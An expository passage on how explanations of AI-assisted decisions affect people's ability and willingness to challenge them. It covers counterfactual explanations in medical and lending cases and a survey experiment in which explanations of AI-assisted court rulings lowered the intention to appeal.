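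A counterfactual can help someone work out which facts to supply. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun. The counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case causes too much iron, so this reasoning does not apply to him. The counterfactual points him to the relevant part of his medical history, although he needs some medical knowledge to see why it matters. Similarly, a counterfactual about income could prompt a refused borrower to submit her new job contract.

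The bank could pick a counterfactual that makes the refusal look sensible, so Huang and Grote would let applicants put their own questions to the model. This is much like the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. The number of questions would be limited, because unlimited questions could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Applicants would also get help from a case worker who knew the law, the model and earlier challenges. This would cost far more than sending a standard letter, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

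A counterfactual mainly helps the refused applicant find evidence. If she could ask only a few questions, she would do well to check her file for errors first and use one question on any she found. She could use the rest to test whether the decision depended on characteristics the bank must not consider, and to find out which missing facts might matter.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also make someone less inclined to challenge a decision at all. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the average ratings on seven-point scales:

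| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to participants feeling that the court had treated them with respect. That may be a good reason for courts to explain their use of AI. But the experiment did not measure whether the rulings were right, so it cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. The participants were also imagining a ruling, and people whose own cases were being decided might behave differently.

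Explaining how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining how it had reached its recommendation (0.93 points). A general description of a system does little to help someone judge a particular ruling, so much of the effect may come from receiving any explanation, as with the empty reasons in earlier experiments. The study had no group that received an empty explanation, so it could not test this.

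A fall in appeals is welcome if people drop only the hopeless ones. Suppose a bank refuses 500 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. If clearer letters reduce the share to 40% in both groups, total appeals fall from 250 to 200, but the number of wrongly refused people who don't appeal rises from 50 to 60. The bank may still take the fall as a sign that applicants accept its decisions. To find out whether its letters help people recognise mistakes, the bank would have to send them for decisions it already knows to be right or wrong and compare the appeal rates.
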